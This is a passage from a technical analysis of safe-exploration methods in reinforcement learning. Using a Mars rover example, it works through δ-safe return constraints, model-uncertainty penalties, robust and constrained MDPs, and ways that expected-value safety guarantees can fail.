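| 10, with $q = 0.95$ | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |

The certified value falls linearly with the number of gates, $m$, while the true probability for independent gates, $q^m$, falls more and more slowly. At $q = 0.99$ the certified value reaches zero after 50 gates, although the rover would still get home about 60% of the time.

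The chance that at least one gate is closed is at most $m(1-q)$, however the gates are correlated. This bound cannot be improved without information about the correlation, because the chance equals $m(1-q)$ when no two gates are ever closed together. Halving the full penalty gives exactly this bound.

The gap is widest when the gates are positively correlated. If all ten gates depend on one thing, such as whether the ground is frozen, the rover has a 95% chance of getting home, but the certified value is zero. The program with separate return policies for each model erred in the opposite direction and certified a room of 100 doors as perfectly safe. With δ = 0.98, a way home through ten gates needs each gate to be open with probability at least 0.999 to be certified.

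### A small error at every step

The outbound penalty can be more restrictive still, because it accumulates for as long as the rover explores. Suppose every step has the same penalty $-\varepsilon$. Discounted visits sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the safety constraint becomes

$$\text{(average certified return value)} \;-\; \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \delta.$$

At $\gamma = 0.999$, the second term, the penalty, is $999\,\varepsilon$. Even if the certified return value is 1 everywhere, $\delta = 0.98$ leaves only 0.02 for the penalty, so $\varepsilon$ must stay below about 0.00002. For a move that either always works or never does, the chance that it never works must then be below about 1 in 100,000. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the left side of the constraint is close to zero.

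The constraint limits the total, so the rover may take a few uncertain steps if the rest are nearly certain. But a single attempt at a gate with $q = 0.99$ uses 0.0198, almost the whole allowance.

The same expression appears in the "simulation lemma", a standard result on how far a policy's value can change when the model is slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the two models disagree about a further $\varepsilon$ of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They track the share on which the models still agree, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. For totals between 0 and 1, the largest possible error is then

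$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon},$$

which never reaches 1. Their example of two models that differ by exactly this much is simple. In one, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, and in the other it slips out with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step.

At $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the new bound is 0.50 and the old one is 0.999. The improvement nearly disappears at high safety levels because, as Lobel and Parr explain, the old bound is the best linear approximation when errors are small. The new bound would raise the permitted $\varepsilon$ by 43% at $\delta = 0.70$ but by only 2% at $\delta = 0.98$.

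Their formula also can't simply replace the penalty in the return program. It compares two models whose difference stays below one ceiling everywhere, whereas σ is an average over the belief, and some models may differ from the mean by far more than this average. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that such bounds are structurally tight, and infers that improvements must come from changing the model's training objective. The bound does seem tight for the small errors that δ = 0.98 allows. A return program can improve on it only by using more information, such as whether a transition fails in the same models where failure does the most harm.

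### No credit for learning on the way home

Some of the caution comes from the δ-safety requirement itself. It assumes a fixed return policy and doesn't account for what the rover would learn on the way home, although a real rover would look around and change its route.

Suppose the way home reaches a fork where one branch leads home and the other over a fatal drop. Either branch is equally likely to be the safe one, and the rover can see which it is on arrival. A rover that acts on what it sees always gets home. Under any fixed return policy, it gets home half the time, because the state does not include what it sees. The certified return value is only 0.25, even when the designer models the drop as an end state, which keeps the penalty as small as possible. Of the 0.75 shortfall, 0.5 comes from the definition and 0.25 from the penalty.

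Moldovan and Abbeel's rovers can see in this way because they observe the exact heights of all neighbouring squares when they enter a new one. The algorithm uses such information only after the rover has collected it. In one grid test, the explorer at first classifies a move to the south-east as unsafe because there is no known return path. After observing more of the map from elsewhere, it reclassifies the move as safe. This works if the return path is visible from somewhere safe. If the rover could see the path only after making the move, it would never make the move.

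Planning for future observations is also hard to do well. Su and Petrik accept that policies with memory can in principle beat memoryless ones in multi-model problems, but in their tests the existing algorithms for computing policies with memory did worse than their own method, which ignores history.

### Random grid worlds

Moldovan and Abbeel tested whether such a strict constraint makes a safe explorer see less of the world. They used random square grids, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same five equally likely heights as before. To control the number of traps, they made an average of 20%, 40% or 60% of the squares inaccessible. They ran 1,000 experiments on grids of 10 by 10 squares, 500 on 20 by 20, 100 on 30 by 30 and 20 on 40 by 40.

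Moldovan and Abbeel compared three kinds of explorer. The first used the safety constraint and their bonus for revealing unknown squares. The second used that bonus without the constraint. The third used either the original R-MAX bonus or the related Near-Bayesian exploration bonus, which produce identical behaviour here because one visit to a square reveals every move out of it.

Each explorer was measured by the fraction of the grid it uncovered, and the constraint increased that fraction. Moldovan and Abbeel plot the medians and quartiles but don't give the numbers or the safety level for these runs. The first two explorers provide the most informative comparison because they use the same bonus and differ only in the constraint. The quartiles for the largest grids are rough because they come from only 20 runs.

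### Mars

In the Mars simulation, each run lasted 15,000 steps. The rover started with a height map based on satellite data and measured the terrain as it drove. Moldovan and Abbeel give these reductions in the entropy of its belief about the heights, with planning times per step:

| Setting | Reduction in entropy | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Safe, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
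| Safe, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Mean-model constraint at 0.98 | about as poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The penalty made the difference at δ = 0.98, since the mean-model constraint at the same level didn't help. Relaxing δ from 0.98 to 0.70 increased the information gained almost fivefold.

Each setting has one reported figure, with no measure of spread across runs or sites. Entropy also falls when the rover measures a familiar square more precisely, so these figures do not directly measure area covered.

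At δ = 0.98, a steady penalty of 0.00002 per step would use up the allowance. The rover could still explore, probably because most moves on smooth ground are far more certain than this limit requires. A 5-degree slope rises 1.75 metres over a 20-metre square. In the rover's initial belief, each height is a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of at least 25 centimetres. At this minimum, if two unseen squares have the same expected height, the chance that the step between them is too steep to climb is below one in a million. If the expected rise is half a metre, the chance is about 1 in 5,000, and the penalty is some 20 times the steady limit. Driving closer removes most of the uncertainty, because a measurement from 20 metres away has an error of only about 2 centimetres. But under a Gaussian distribution a failed climb always has some probability, which would explain why Moldovan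 and Abbeel found exploration at δ = 1 impossible on this terrain.

The paper does not report, for either experiment, how often a rover gets home when recalled. This would have been easy to measure because the simulator has the true heights and every move is deterministic given those heights, so a path search from the rover's square shows whether it can return. If the program overestimated failure by the single-gate factor of two throughout, the rover's true average return probability at δ = 0.70 would have been about 0.85, but the paper has no data to check this against.

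Planning with the penalty took about three to seven times as long as planning without any constraint. Replanning at each of 15,000 steps takes about 24 hours in total at δ = 0.98 and 46 hours at δ = 0.90. That would be acceptable for this rover, since at top speed it covers only about 20 metres in the 16.6 minutes that instructions take to arrive from Earth. However, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call the repeated linear program "computationally demanding even for small state spaces".

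The size of the squares matters a great deal. Turchetta and colleagues modelled a 120 by 70 metre part of the same site as 8,400 one-metre squares. At that resolution, the whole area in Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation would have two million squares. In 2011, Moldovan and Abbeel expected a version of their method written in a faster programming language, with a commercial solver, to handle 10,000 states or more.

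### Correcting the correction

A tighter bound has to recover some of what the simple penalty discards. The iterative scheme in Moldovan and Abbeel's 2011 workshop paper is meant to do this by recalculating the exact correction from Lemma 3 for each new policy.

If the procedure settles on a policy, the computed value is exact because the correction is for that policy. Before then, the correction is for a different policy from the one the program is choosing, so the value can be badly wrong.

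Suppose a rover faces two gates, A and B. Exactly one is open, with equal odds, and the rover can retry. If the first policy always tries A, the rover gets home only in the model where A is open. The correction for an attempt at A is $-1/4$. For an attempt at B it is $+1/4$, because B is open in the model where the rover would otherwise be stuck. The next linear program therefore switches entirely to B and computes a return "probability" of 1.5. The corrections are then reversed, so the following program switches back to A.

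This continues forever. Both policies get the rover home only half the time, although choosing a gate at random on each attempt would always succeed. If only one of 100 gates is open, the iteration can switch among policies that succeed 1% of the time.

Limiting how far the visit counts may move in each round solves this example at once. As soon as the rover tries both gates with some probability, it gets home in both models and the corrections vanish. In general, though, Moldovan and Abbeel found it hard to control how many rounds the method needs, and they expect it to reach only a local optimum.

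A local optimum can be poor. Suppose an agent meets two forks in a row, and a wrong turn at either is fatal. The way home is left at both forks with probability 0.6 and right at both with probability 0.4. A policy that turns right twice succeeds with probability 0.4. Changing either turn alone lowers this to zero, so a method that accepts only small improvements never reaches the policy of turning left twice, which succeeds with probability 0.6.

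The 2011 scheme's argument for a local optimum also relies on the corrected linear program having the same gradient as the original problem, so that both respond in the same way to a small change in policy. This fails when the rover's location is evidence about which model is true. Suppose the way home first crosses a bridge that holds only in model 2, which has probability 0.4. It then reaches a fork where the way home is left in model 1 and right in model 2, and a wrong turn is fatal. A rover that reaches the fork must be in model 2, so it should turn right, and this policy gets it home with probability 0.4 overall. But home is worth 1 in both models, so the correction at the fork is zero, and the linear program's solution is to turn left because model 1 is more likely in the original belief. The scheme therefore settles on a policy that never gets the rover home, however small the steps.

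Su and Petrik criticise Weight-Select-Update, an earlier algorithm for multi-model problems, for the same mistake of using the initial model weights in every state. Their method, which updates those weights, would turn right after the bridge, but it could still stop at a local maximum at the two forks.

A designer can also keep the penalised program unchanged and evaluate its solution afterwards, which is easy when the list of models is manageable. For the single gate, the evaluation gives a return probability of 0.8 for a trip that the program certifies at 0.6. A designer who needs an average of 0.8 could therefore run the program at a lower δ and accept a solution only if its evaluated return probability is at least 0.8. This recovers some of the lost exploration and keeps the guarantee, provided the list contains every model in the belief.

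## From an average across models to the true environment

A δ-safe policy returns the agent home with probability at least δ on average over the belief. The agent faces only one environment, though, and its return probability there may be much lower. A larger penalty can make the bound hold for every plausible model, but the agent then has to know far more before it starts exploring.

### What an average of 0.98 allows

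Let $r_P$ again be the return probability at recall in model $P$. The failure probability $1-r_P$ averages at most $1-\delta$ over the belief. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, and here it gives

$$\Pr_\beta(r_P \le p) \le \frac{1-\delta}{1-p}.$$

At δ = 0.98, a belief can assign up to 4% probability to models with at most an even chance of return, and up to 2% to models with no way back at all. It can reach either limit if return is certain in all the other models.

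If the belief gives the true model weight $w$, that model's failures alone contribute $w(1-r_{\text{true}})$ to the average, so

$$r_{\text{true}} \ge 1 - \frac{1-\delta}{w}.$$

The true return probability is then at least 0.96 for $w = 0.5$ and at least 0.8 for $w = 0.1$. For $w \le 0.02$ there is no guarantee.

A realistic belief gives each model little weight. In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid, each unseen square has five equally likely heights. Two unseen squares give 25 models with weight 0.04 each, which guarantees a return probability of only 0.5. Three give 125 models with weight 0.008 each, which guarantees nothing. Models with the same return probability can be merged, so only squares that affect that probability matter, but a long route through unseen terrain has many more than three of them.

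### Many deployments or one

The average can be read as a frequency. If an operator sends rovers to many sites that vary as the belief describes, then in the long run at least 98% of the recalled rovers will get home. A belief whose probabilities match frequencies in this way is called calibrated.

This works only if the sites are different. If the operator sends 100 rovers to one site, they all face the same true model. Suppose the average is 0.98 because return is certain in most models and impossible in the rest. Then there is a 2% chance that none of the 100 rovers comes back. If instead each rover has an independent 2% chance of an accident in every model, the operator can expect to lose about two rovers and will almost certainly not lose them all.

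A wrong prior weakens even the long-run interpretation of the average. Return probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if the distribution of sites differs from the belief, the average return probability can fall by up to the total variation distance between the two. A distance of 0.1 could lower it from 0.98 to 0.88. If the bad models are five times as common as the belief implies, the failure rate can rise from 2% to 10%.

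There is no such limit when the belief leaves out the true model. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars belief covers only heights, and every model in it lets the rover climb any slope of up to 5 degrees. If loose sand stops the rover on a 4-degree slope, measuring heights will not correct the belief.

Optimisation makes these errors worse. The program maximises reward over the trips it can certify, so it tends to pick trips whose safety the belief overestimates. A belief can be calibrated over all moves and still be overconfident about the ones the program selects. Trial and error may not reveal this in time, since the first failure may strand the rover.

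### A penalty that covers every plausible model

We can get a guarantee for the true environment by replacing the average model error σ with an upper bound on the error. Let $\hat P$ be a reference model, such as the mean model or an estimate from data. Suppose that for every state-action pair $(s,a)$, the true transition probabilities $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ are within total variation distance $\varepsilon(s,a)$ of $\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)$.

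Fix a policy whose expected total reward always lies between 0 and 1, and let $V(s)$ be its value in the true model. Splitting $P$ into $\hat P$ and the difference gives

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \big(P - \hat P\big)(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

So $V$ is also the policy's value in the reference model if each action earns an extra reward equal to the middle sum. As in the derivation of σ, that sum is at least minus the total variation distance, and therefore at least $-\varepsilon(s,a)$. Using $-\varepsilon$ as the extra reward gives a lower bound on the true value. (The return trip has no discounting, but the bound holds for every discount factor below 1, and therefore also in the limit.)

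This argument never averages over a belief, so it holds separately for each model in the set. The designer solves the return problem with $-\varepsilon$ in place of σ to get $v^*$, and then imposes

$$\sum_{s,a}\big[(1-\gamma)\,v^*(s) - \gamma\,\varepsilon(s,a)\big]\,x(s,a) \ge \delta,$$

where $x$ counts visits in the reference model. Any solution gives a return probability of at least δ in every model in the set, averaged only over recall time and chance. The program is an inner approximation of the "every model" requirement, which is NP-hard to impose exactly even for two models.

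A gate that is either permanently open or permanently closed shows the drawback of this approach, because the set has to contain both possibilities. If the reference model gives success probability $q$, its distance from the closed gate is $q$, so ε must be at least $q$. The return equation $v = -\varepsilon + q + (1-q)v$ then has no positive solution. The certified return value is therefore zero no matter how likely the gate is to be open, whereas the belief average gave 0.6 for $q = 0.8$. No method could guarantee a higher value, because the rover cannot return if the gate is closed.

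A rover with this guarantee therefore has to measure its way back before relying on it. The Mars simulation has about 20,000 moves between neighbouring squares. To be 99% confident about all of them together, a designer could treat a climb as certain only if its expected rise is at least about 4.9 standard deviations below the limit of 1.75 metres. Before the rover takes any measurements, the standard deviation of a rise is at least 35 centimetres, so only climbs with an expected rise of about 2 centimetres or less qualify. After it measures the height from the neighbouring square, climbs of up to about 1.65 metres qualify. These figures still assume Gaussian errors, but an operator can test a sensor's errors more easily than a prior over unseen terrain.

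### How many trials it takes

If the designer has to estimate the transitions by counting outcomes, the numbers become extreme. With γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.98, a steady error must stay below about 0.00002 per step. For a move with two outcomes, total variation distance is simply the error in the success probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, puts the chance of an error above ε after $n$ trials at no more than $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For 99% confidence,

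$$n = \frac{\ln 200}{2 \times 0.00002^2} \approx 6.6 \text{ billion}.$$

That is for one state-action pair. For 20,000 pairs at once, the figure is about 19 billion trials each.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more trials than necessary here because it doesn't account for how little a nearly certain outcome varies. If a move fails with probability above 0.00002, the chance of seeing no failure in 230,000 trials is below 1%, so 230,000 trials without a failure are enough. That is nearly 30,000 times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires, but still far more than a rover could make on each slope, and one failure might end the mission. Counting can support a high safety level only if many moves share the same unknown probability, or if the trials take place somewhere a failure does no harm.

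### Letting the solver choose the model

A confidence set contains the models that the data have not ruled out at a chosen confidence level. A linear program can treat the model as another unknown by using variables $y(s,a,s') = x(s,a)P(s' \mid s,a)$, the expected visits to $(s,a)$ that lead to $s'$. If the confidence set bounds $P(s' \mid s,a)$ between $l$ and $u$, the program can express this as the linear constraint $l\,x(s,a) \le y(s,a,s') \le u\,x(s,a)$.

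The solver will then choose whichever model makes the requirement easiest to meet. Suppose the chance of a fatal fall on the way home is between 1% and 5%. The program can assume 1% and accept the trip at δ = 0.98, although the rover may get home only 95% of the time. This is an outer relaxation, like the optimistic program for constrained MDPs described earlier.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that overestimating the cost of each action doesn't fix the problem, because the policy may reach costly states more often in the true model than in the one the solver picked. Their algorithm therefore adds a penalty for transition error. With the simple bound above, this penalty would have to be $2\varepsilon$, because the true model and the chosen one can lie on opposite sides of the estimate. *Safe Multi-Objective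 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar inequality to limit how far the visit counts themselves can differ between two models.

An earlier algorithm, DOPE, multiplied the transition error by $2H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and so the largest possible total cost. Yu and colleagues replace this factor with $8\sqrt H$ plus some extra terms, using the fact that future costs cannot vary greatly at every step. This lowers the regret bound from order $H^3$ to $H^{2.5}$, and with high probability no episode violates the expected-cost constraint.

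The bound scales better, but its constants are very large. One of the extra terms is at least $10^4H^2S^2$ divided by the number of trials, where $S$ is the number of states. With 10 states and 30 steps, that term alone, including its logarithmic factor, exceeds the largest possible cost until the agent has tried an action more than a billion times. A designer who uses the theorem's exact penalty is therefore unlikely to be able to certify even a small problem.

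### Auditing a fixed policy

Once the policy is fixed, a linear program can look for the model in which it does worst. Let $h(s)$ be a lower bound on the return probability from $s$ that holds in every plausible model. The audit of an outbound policy $\pi$ is

$$\min_{x,y \ge 0}\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s h(s)\,x(s)$$

subject to, for all states and actions,

$$x(s) = \alpha(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} y(s',a',s), \qquad \sum_{s'} y(s,a,s') = \pi(a \mid s)\,x(s),$$

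$$l(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,x(s) \le y(s,a,s') \le u(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,x(s).$$

Everything except $x$ and $y$ is known, so the program is linear. To compute $h$ for a fixed return policy, one can run value iteration from zero with the worst plausible transition probabilities at each step. The resulting bound is safe but may be too strict, because it allows the same action to have different transition probabilities on the way out and on the way back.

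*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) proves a more general version for discounted costs. It also allows curved limits on the errors, such as ellipsoids, which turn the audit into a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle well. The proof divides by the visit counts, so it assumes that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. A rover that always starts at home violates this assumption, but the program still works if the set of models is bounded, because a state with no visits then has no outgoing flow and can be assigned any plausible transitions.

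An audit can be much less strict than the penalty. Suppose each attempt at a slope succeeds with probability 0.9, give or take 0.05, and a failure leaves the rover where it was. The penalised return value is 0.944, but a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home in every plausible model. The audit also recovers Lobel and Parr's sharper bound in their example of an agent that may slip out of a rewarding state, because ε, unlike σ, is an upper limit. The audit can therefore be the final check on a penalised program run at a lower δ.

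The linear program relies on each state's transitions varying independently of the others, a property called rectangularity. Grand-Clément suggests checking that no unknown parameter affects the transitions out of two different states. Terrain heights fail this check because each square's height affects the moves out of all the neighbouring squares.

A designer can enlarge the set until it is rectangular, which keeps the guarantee valid but may make the guarantee useless. In the earlier example where exactly one of two gates is open, the enlarged set also includes the case where both are closed, so the audit gives zero even for a rover that keeps trying both. If the designer doesn't enlarge the set, the evaluation problem is NP-hard unless there are few enough models to check one by one.

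The shape of the set matters less. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the limit is on total variation distance and the discount factor is fixed, the number of arithmetic steps in an exact audit is polynomial in the size of the problem. If the limit is on Euclidean distance, comparing the worst case with a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem with no known polynomial algorithm. The worst case is still easy to approximate, though, and an approximation is enough for an audit that leaves a small margin.

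### Mixing in a safe baseline

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) combines an optimistic search with a pessimistic check. "Adversarial" here means that the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes while the transition probabilities stay fixed. This setting suits exploration because a bonus for unfamiliar places changes as the agent learns.

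The algorithm they build on first chooses a policy from an optimistic set. It then finds the largest plausible number of visits to each state-action pair and uses these to bound the policy's cost. This bound can be stricter than the audit above because different pairs may reach their maximum in different models. If the bound is too high, the algorithm tosses a biased coin before the episode to decide whether to run the new policy or a baseline already known to be safe.

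The return requirement takes this form if each episode includes the trip home and has a cost of 1 when the agent is not home by the end. At δ = 0.98 the permitted expected cost is 0.02, and staying at home is a possible baseline with cost 0. If the new policy might fail with probability 0.10, the algorithm runs it in one episode out of five and keeps the agent at home in the others, so the average cost is 0.02. In the episodes that use the new policy, the failure probability may still be 0.10.

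Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm first spends some episodes finding a baseline with a larger safety margin. If the initial margin is $d$ and the largest possible one is $\rho$, the algorithm's regret after $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt T/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$, up to logarithms and other problem parameters. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence. A rover that can wait safely at home gains nothing from this search, because waiting already has the largest possible margin, $1-\delta$. At $\delta = 0.98$, the factor $1/\rho$ is 50.

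These guarantees also assume that every episode starts afresh. A rover stuck in a crater can't start its next episode from home, so they apply directly only to simulators, replaceable machines or systems that someone can reset.

### Optimising against the worst case

In 2012, it seemed impossible to Moldovan and Abbeel to use worst-case methods to constrain safety while maximising a different exploration reward. The program with the ε-penalty does this approximately. Doing it exactly requires solving a robust constrained MDP, in which the constraints must hold in every plausible model and the reward is usually also measured in its own worst case. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) defines this problem for general sets of models.

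The worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the constraint. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that if each policy is paired with its own worst model, the resulting set of occupancy measures may not be convex, so a blend of two measures in the set may be one that no policy achieves in its worst model. Both the linear program and the usual proof of strong duality depend on such blends staying in the set. Strong duality means that choosing the best Lagrange multiplier for a constraint gives the same optimal reward as imposing the constraint directly.

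*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that strong duality can fail when the model is uncertain. In its counterexample, an agent earns 1 for each step in state A and must also visit state B. From A it can stay or try to move to B, which succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From B it always returns to A. The discount factor is 0.5.

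Suppose the agent's discounted visits to B must total at least 1/9. (Ma and colleagues print a threshold of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9.) This constraint is hardest to meet when moves rarely succeed, but the reward is lowest when they often succeed. The best memoryless policy tries to move 47% of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.700. The multiplier method gives 1.727, which no memoryless policy can guarantee.

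In this example, the agent can close the gap by tossing a fair coin once at the start and then either always staying or always trying to move. This mixture guarantees 1/9 of a visit and a reward of 1.727. The toss would not help in a single known model, but with two worst-case models, no single memoryless policy can match the mixture in both.

Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm without multipliers. When the policy violates a constraint, the algorithm improves that constraint. Otherwise it improves the reward, and it keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. They prove that it gets close to the optimum, but both the loss of reward and the permitted violation include a term proportional to the size of the set of models. If only 0.02 of failure is allowed, this violation could use up all of it.

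Computation is another barrier. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard when there can be any number of constraints, even if the uncertainty is rectangular. With a single return requirement and rectangular uncertainty, feasibility is easy to check, because robust dynamic programming finds the best worst-case return probability.

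The same paper corrects earlier claims, including those of the 2024 epigraph paper, that a simple gradient method always finds a nearly optimal policy. Kitamura and colleagues give an example with three states and two models in which one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. Every small change to the first policy makes it worse, so a gradient method that starts there and takes small steps stays nearby.

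Varagapriya instead gives the exact problem to a general-purpose solver. When the policy is unknown, the constraints multiply its probabilities by other unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex, whereas the ε-penalised program remains linear. On a machine-repair problem with seven states, the solver found the optimum in some cases, but in others it still had a gap of up to 18% between its upper and lower bounds after four hours. With 25 states and a two-hour limit, the gaps ranged from 5% to 88%, and only one was below 10%.

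## From an expected return to single runs and repeated replanning

An agent that knows every transition probability can meet the return requirement and still be almost certain to lose the ability to return. The requirement limits an average over random outcomes and recall times, for one plan from one starting point. A real agent has a single run, which may last much longer than the average wait for recall, and it usually replans many times. From here on, we assume the model is known, to separate these problems from model error.

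### Losses that come late

Suppose an agent plans to stay at home until step $\tau$ and to be in a trap from then on. Recall finds it in the trap only if no recall has come before step $\tau$, which has probability $\gamma^\tau$. The plan is therefore δ-safe whenever

$$\gamma^\tau \le 1-\delta.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.98$, this holds from step 390 on, even though the agent is certain to strand itself if nobody recalls it first. With $\gamma = 0.999$, which Moldovan and Abbeel used for Mars runs of 15,000 steps, it holds from step 3,911. Recalls after step 15,000 have a combined weight of about 3 in 10 million, so the end of such a mission hardly affects the constraint.

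The constraint does limit early losses. Let $L_t = 1 - \mathbb{E}[v^*(S_t)]$ be the expected loss of return probability by step $t$, for an agent that starts at home. In a known model this loss never shrinks. The best return probability $v^*(s)$ is at least as high as its average over the next states, whichever action the agent takes, so no action can raise it on average. The constraint therefore gives

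$$1-\delta \;\ge\; \sum_{t \ge 0}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t L_t \;\ge\; L_H \sum_{t \ge H}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t \;=\; \gamma^H L_H,$$

and so

$$L_H \le \frac{1-\delta}{\gamma^H}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.98$, the expected loss is at most 5.5% by step 100, 15% by step 200 and 41% by step 300. From step 390 on, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. No better bound exists, because an agent that enters a trap at step $H$ with probability equal to the bound, and takes no other risk, meets the constraint with equality.

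The bound also limits the risk in a single run. Since $v^*(S_t)$ cannot rise on average, Doob's maximal inequality limits the chance that it ever drops very low. In the example, the agent's best return probability has at most a 0.055/0.5, or 11%, chance of falling to one half or less at any point in the first 100 steps.

A designer who wants an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$ by step $H$ can set $\delta = 1 - \varepsilon\gamma^H$. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $H = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives $\delta \approx 0.993$. For $H = 1{,}000$, $\delta$ differs from 1 by less than $10^{-6}$, the precision to which Moldovan and Abbeel limited their solver. It is easier to raise $\gamma$ until the average wait for recall is much longer than the mission. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\delta = 0.98$, the bound on expected loss at step 100 is 2.2%. When the model is uncertain, however, raising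 $\gamma$ also increases the outbound penalty, which grows with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

The other option is to use the undiscounted program with the recall time fixed at the last step. Because the loss never shrinks, this also covers every earlier recall time. But the program needs a variable for each state-action pair at each step, so the Mars simulation, with 20,000 pairs and 15,000 steps, would need 300 million variables.

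### Good runs that pay for bad ones

An expected limit also allows an agent to behave recklessly in some runs if it is careful enough in others. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must get through a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky. Rocks damage the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover can look into tunnel A before choosing, and its observation is correct 80% of the time.

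The expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8 if the rover sees rocks and falls to 2 if it sees none. The two observations are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5, which meets the limit. This is the optimal policy. But in half of all runs, the rover takes tunnel A after seeing rocks, when the expected cost is 8, even though a tunnel without rocks is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". Forbidding random policies doesn't prevent it, because this policy is deterministic.

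The return requirement has the same weakness. At $\delta = 0.98$, a rover's plan is still δ-safe if the rover will drive into a crater whenever some visible event with a probability of 2% occurs, provided that it takes no risk otherwise. If the event occurred, the operators would watch the rover carry out a plan with no chance of return.

This behaviour doesn't seem to be confined to contrived examples. Ho and colleagues ran a standard solver for expected-cost limits on six test problems and tracked how much of the limit remained during each run. The policies exceeded the limit in 36% to 75% of runs.

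McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a much stricter requirement, that the total cost so far stay within a budget $B$ throughout every run. In their example, the agent first incurs a cost of $B$ or 0 with equal probability, whatever it does. It can then buy a reward for a further $B$. If only the expected total must stay within $B$, a memoryless agent buys the reward half the time and spends $2B$ in a quarter of its runs.

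An agent that bought only when the first cost was zero would earn the same expected reward at the same expected cost and would never overspend. A linear program over ordinary states cannot represent that policy, because the state doesn't record the first cost. Tightening the budget doesn't help either, because if expected cost is limited to $B/2$, the first cost uses up the whole limit and the agent can never buy.

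McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that satisfy an expected limit can break the at-all-times limit by any amount, as can policies that satisfy a chance constraint, which limits the probability of overspending. In their example for this result, the first cost alone can exceed the budget, so no policy could have stayed within it. A fairer example is a gamble that the agent can decline and spend nothing. If the gamble costs $B/p$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, its expected cost is $B$. An expected limit of $B$ therefore allows it however small $p$ is, and so however large the loss. A chance constraint that tolerates overspending with probability $p$ also allows it.

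A chance constraint also gives the agent no reason to be careful once it has exceeded the limit, because each run counts as at most one violation.

Limiting the variance of the total cost does not solve the problem, because it can favor a policy that raises costs deliberately. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal odds and the second stage normally costs 10, so the total has a variance of 25. If the permitted variance is below 25, the best available policy chooses a second-stage cost of 20 whenever the first stage costs 0, so that the total is always 20.

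### A fresh allowance with every plan

Algorithm 1, Moldovan and Abbeel's exploration loop, replans after every action, and each new plan may again use the whole allowance of $1-\delta$. Suppose that at each step the agent comes across a passage that it can explore only at that moment, with a 2% chance of a fatal fall. Let $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.98$. The agent considers the plan of exploring this one passage and then waiting somewhere safe. With probability 0.01, recall comes before it moves. Otherwise, it can return with probability 0.98. The plan's return probability is

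$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.9802,$$

which meets the requirement. If the agent survives, it finds another passage, makes the same calculation and may explore again. After 50 steps, the probability that it can still return is $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36. Averaged over the random recall time, the return probability of an agent that behaves like this is

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.98} \approx 0.34,$$

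although every plan it made promised at least 0.98.

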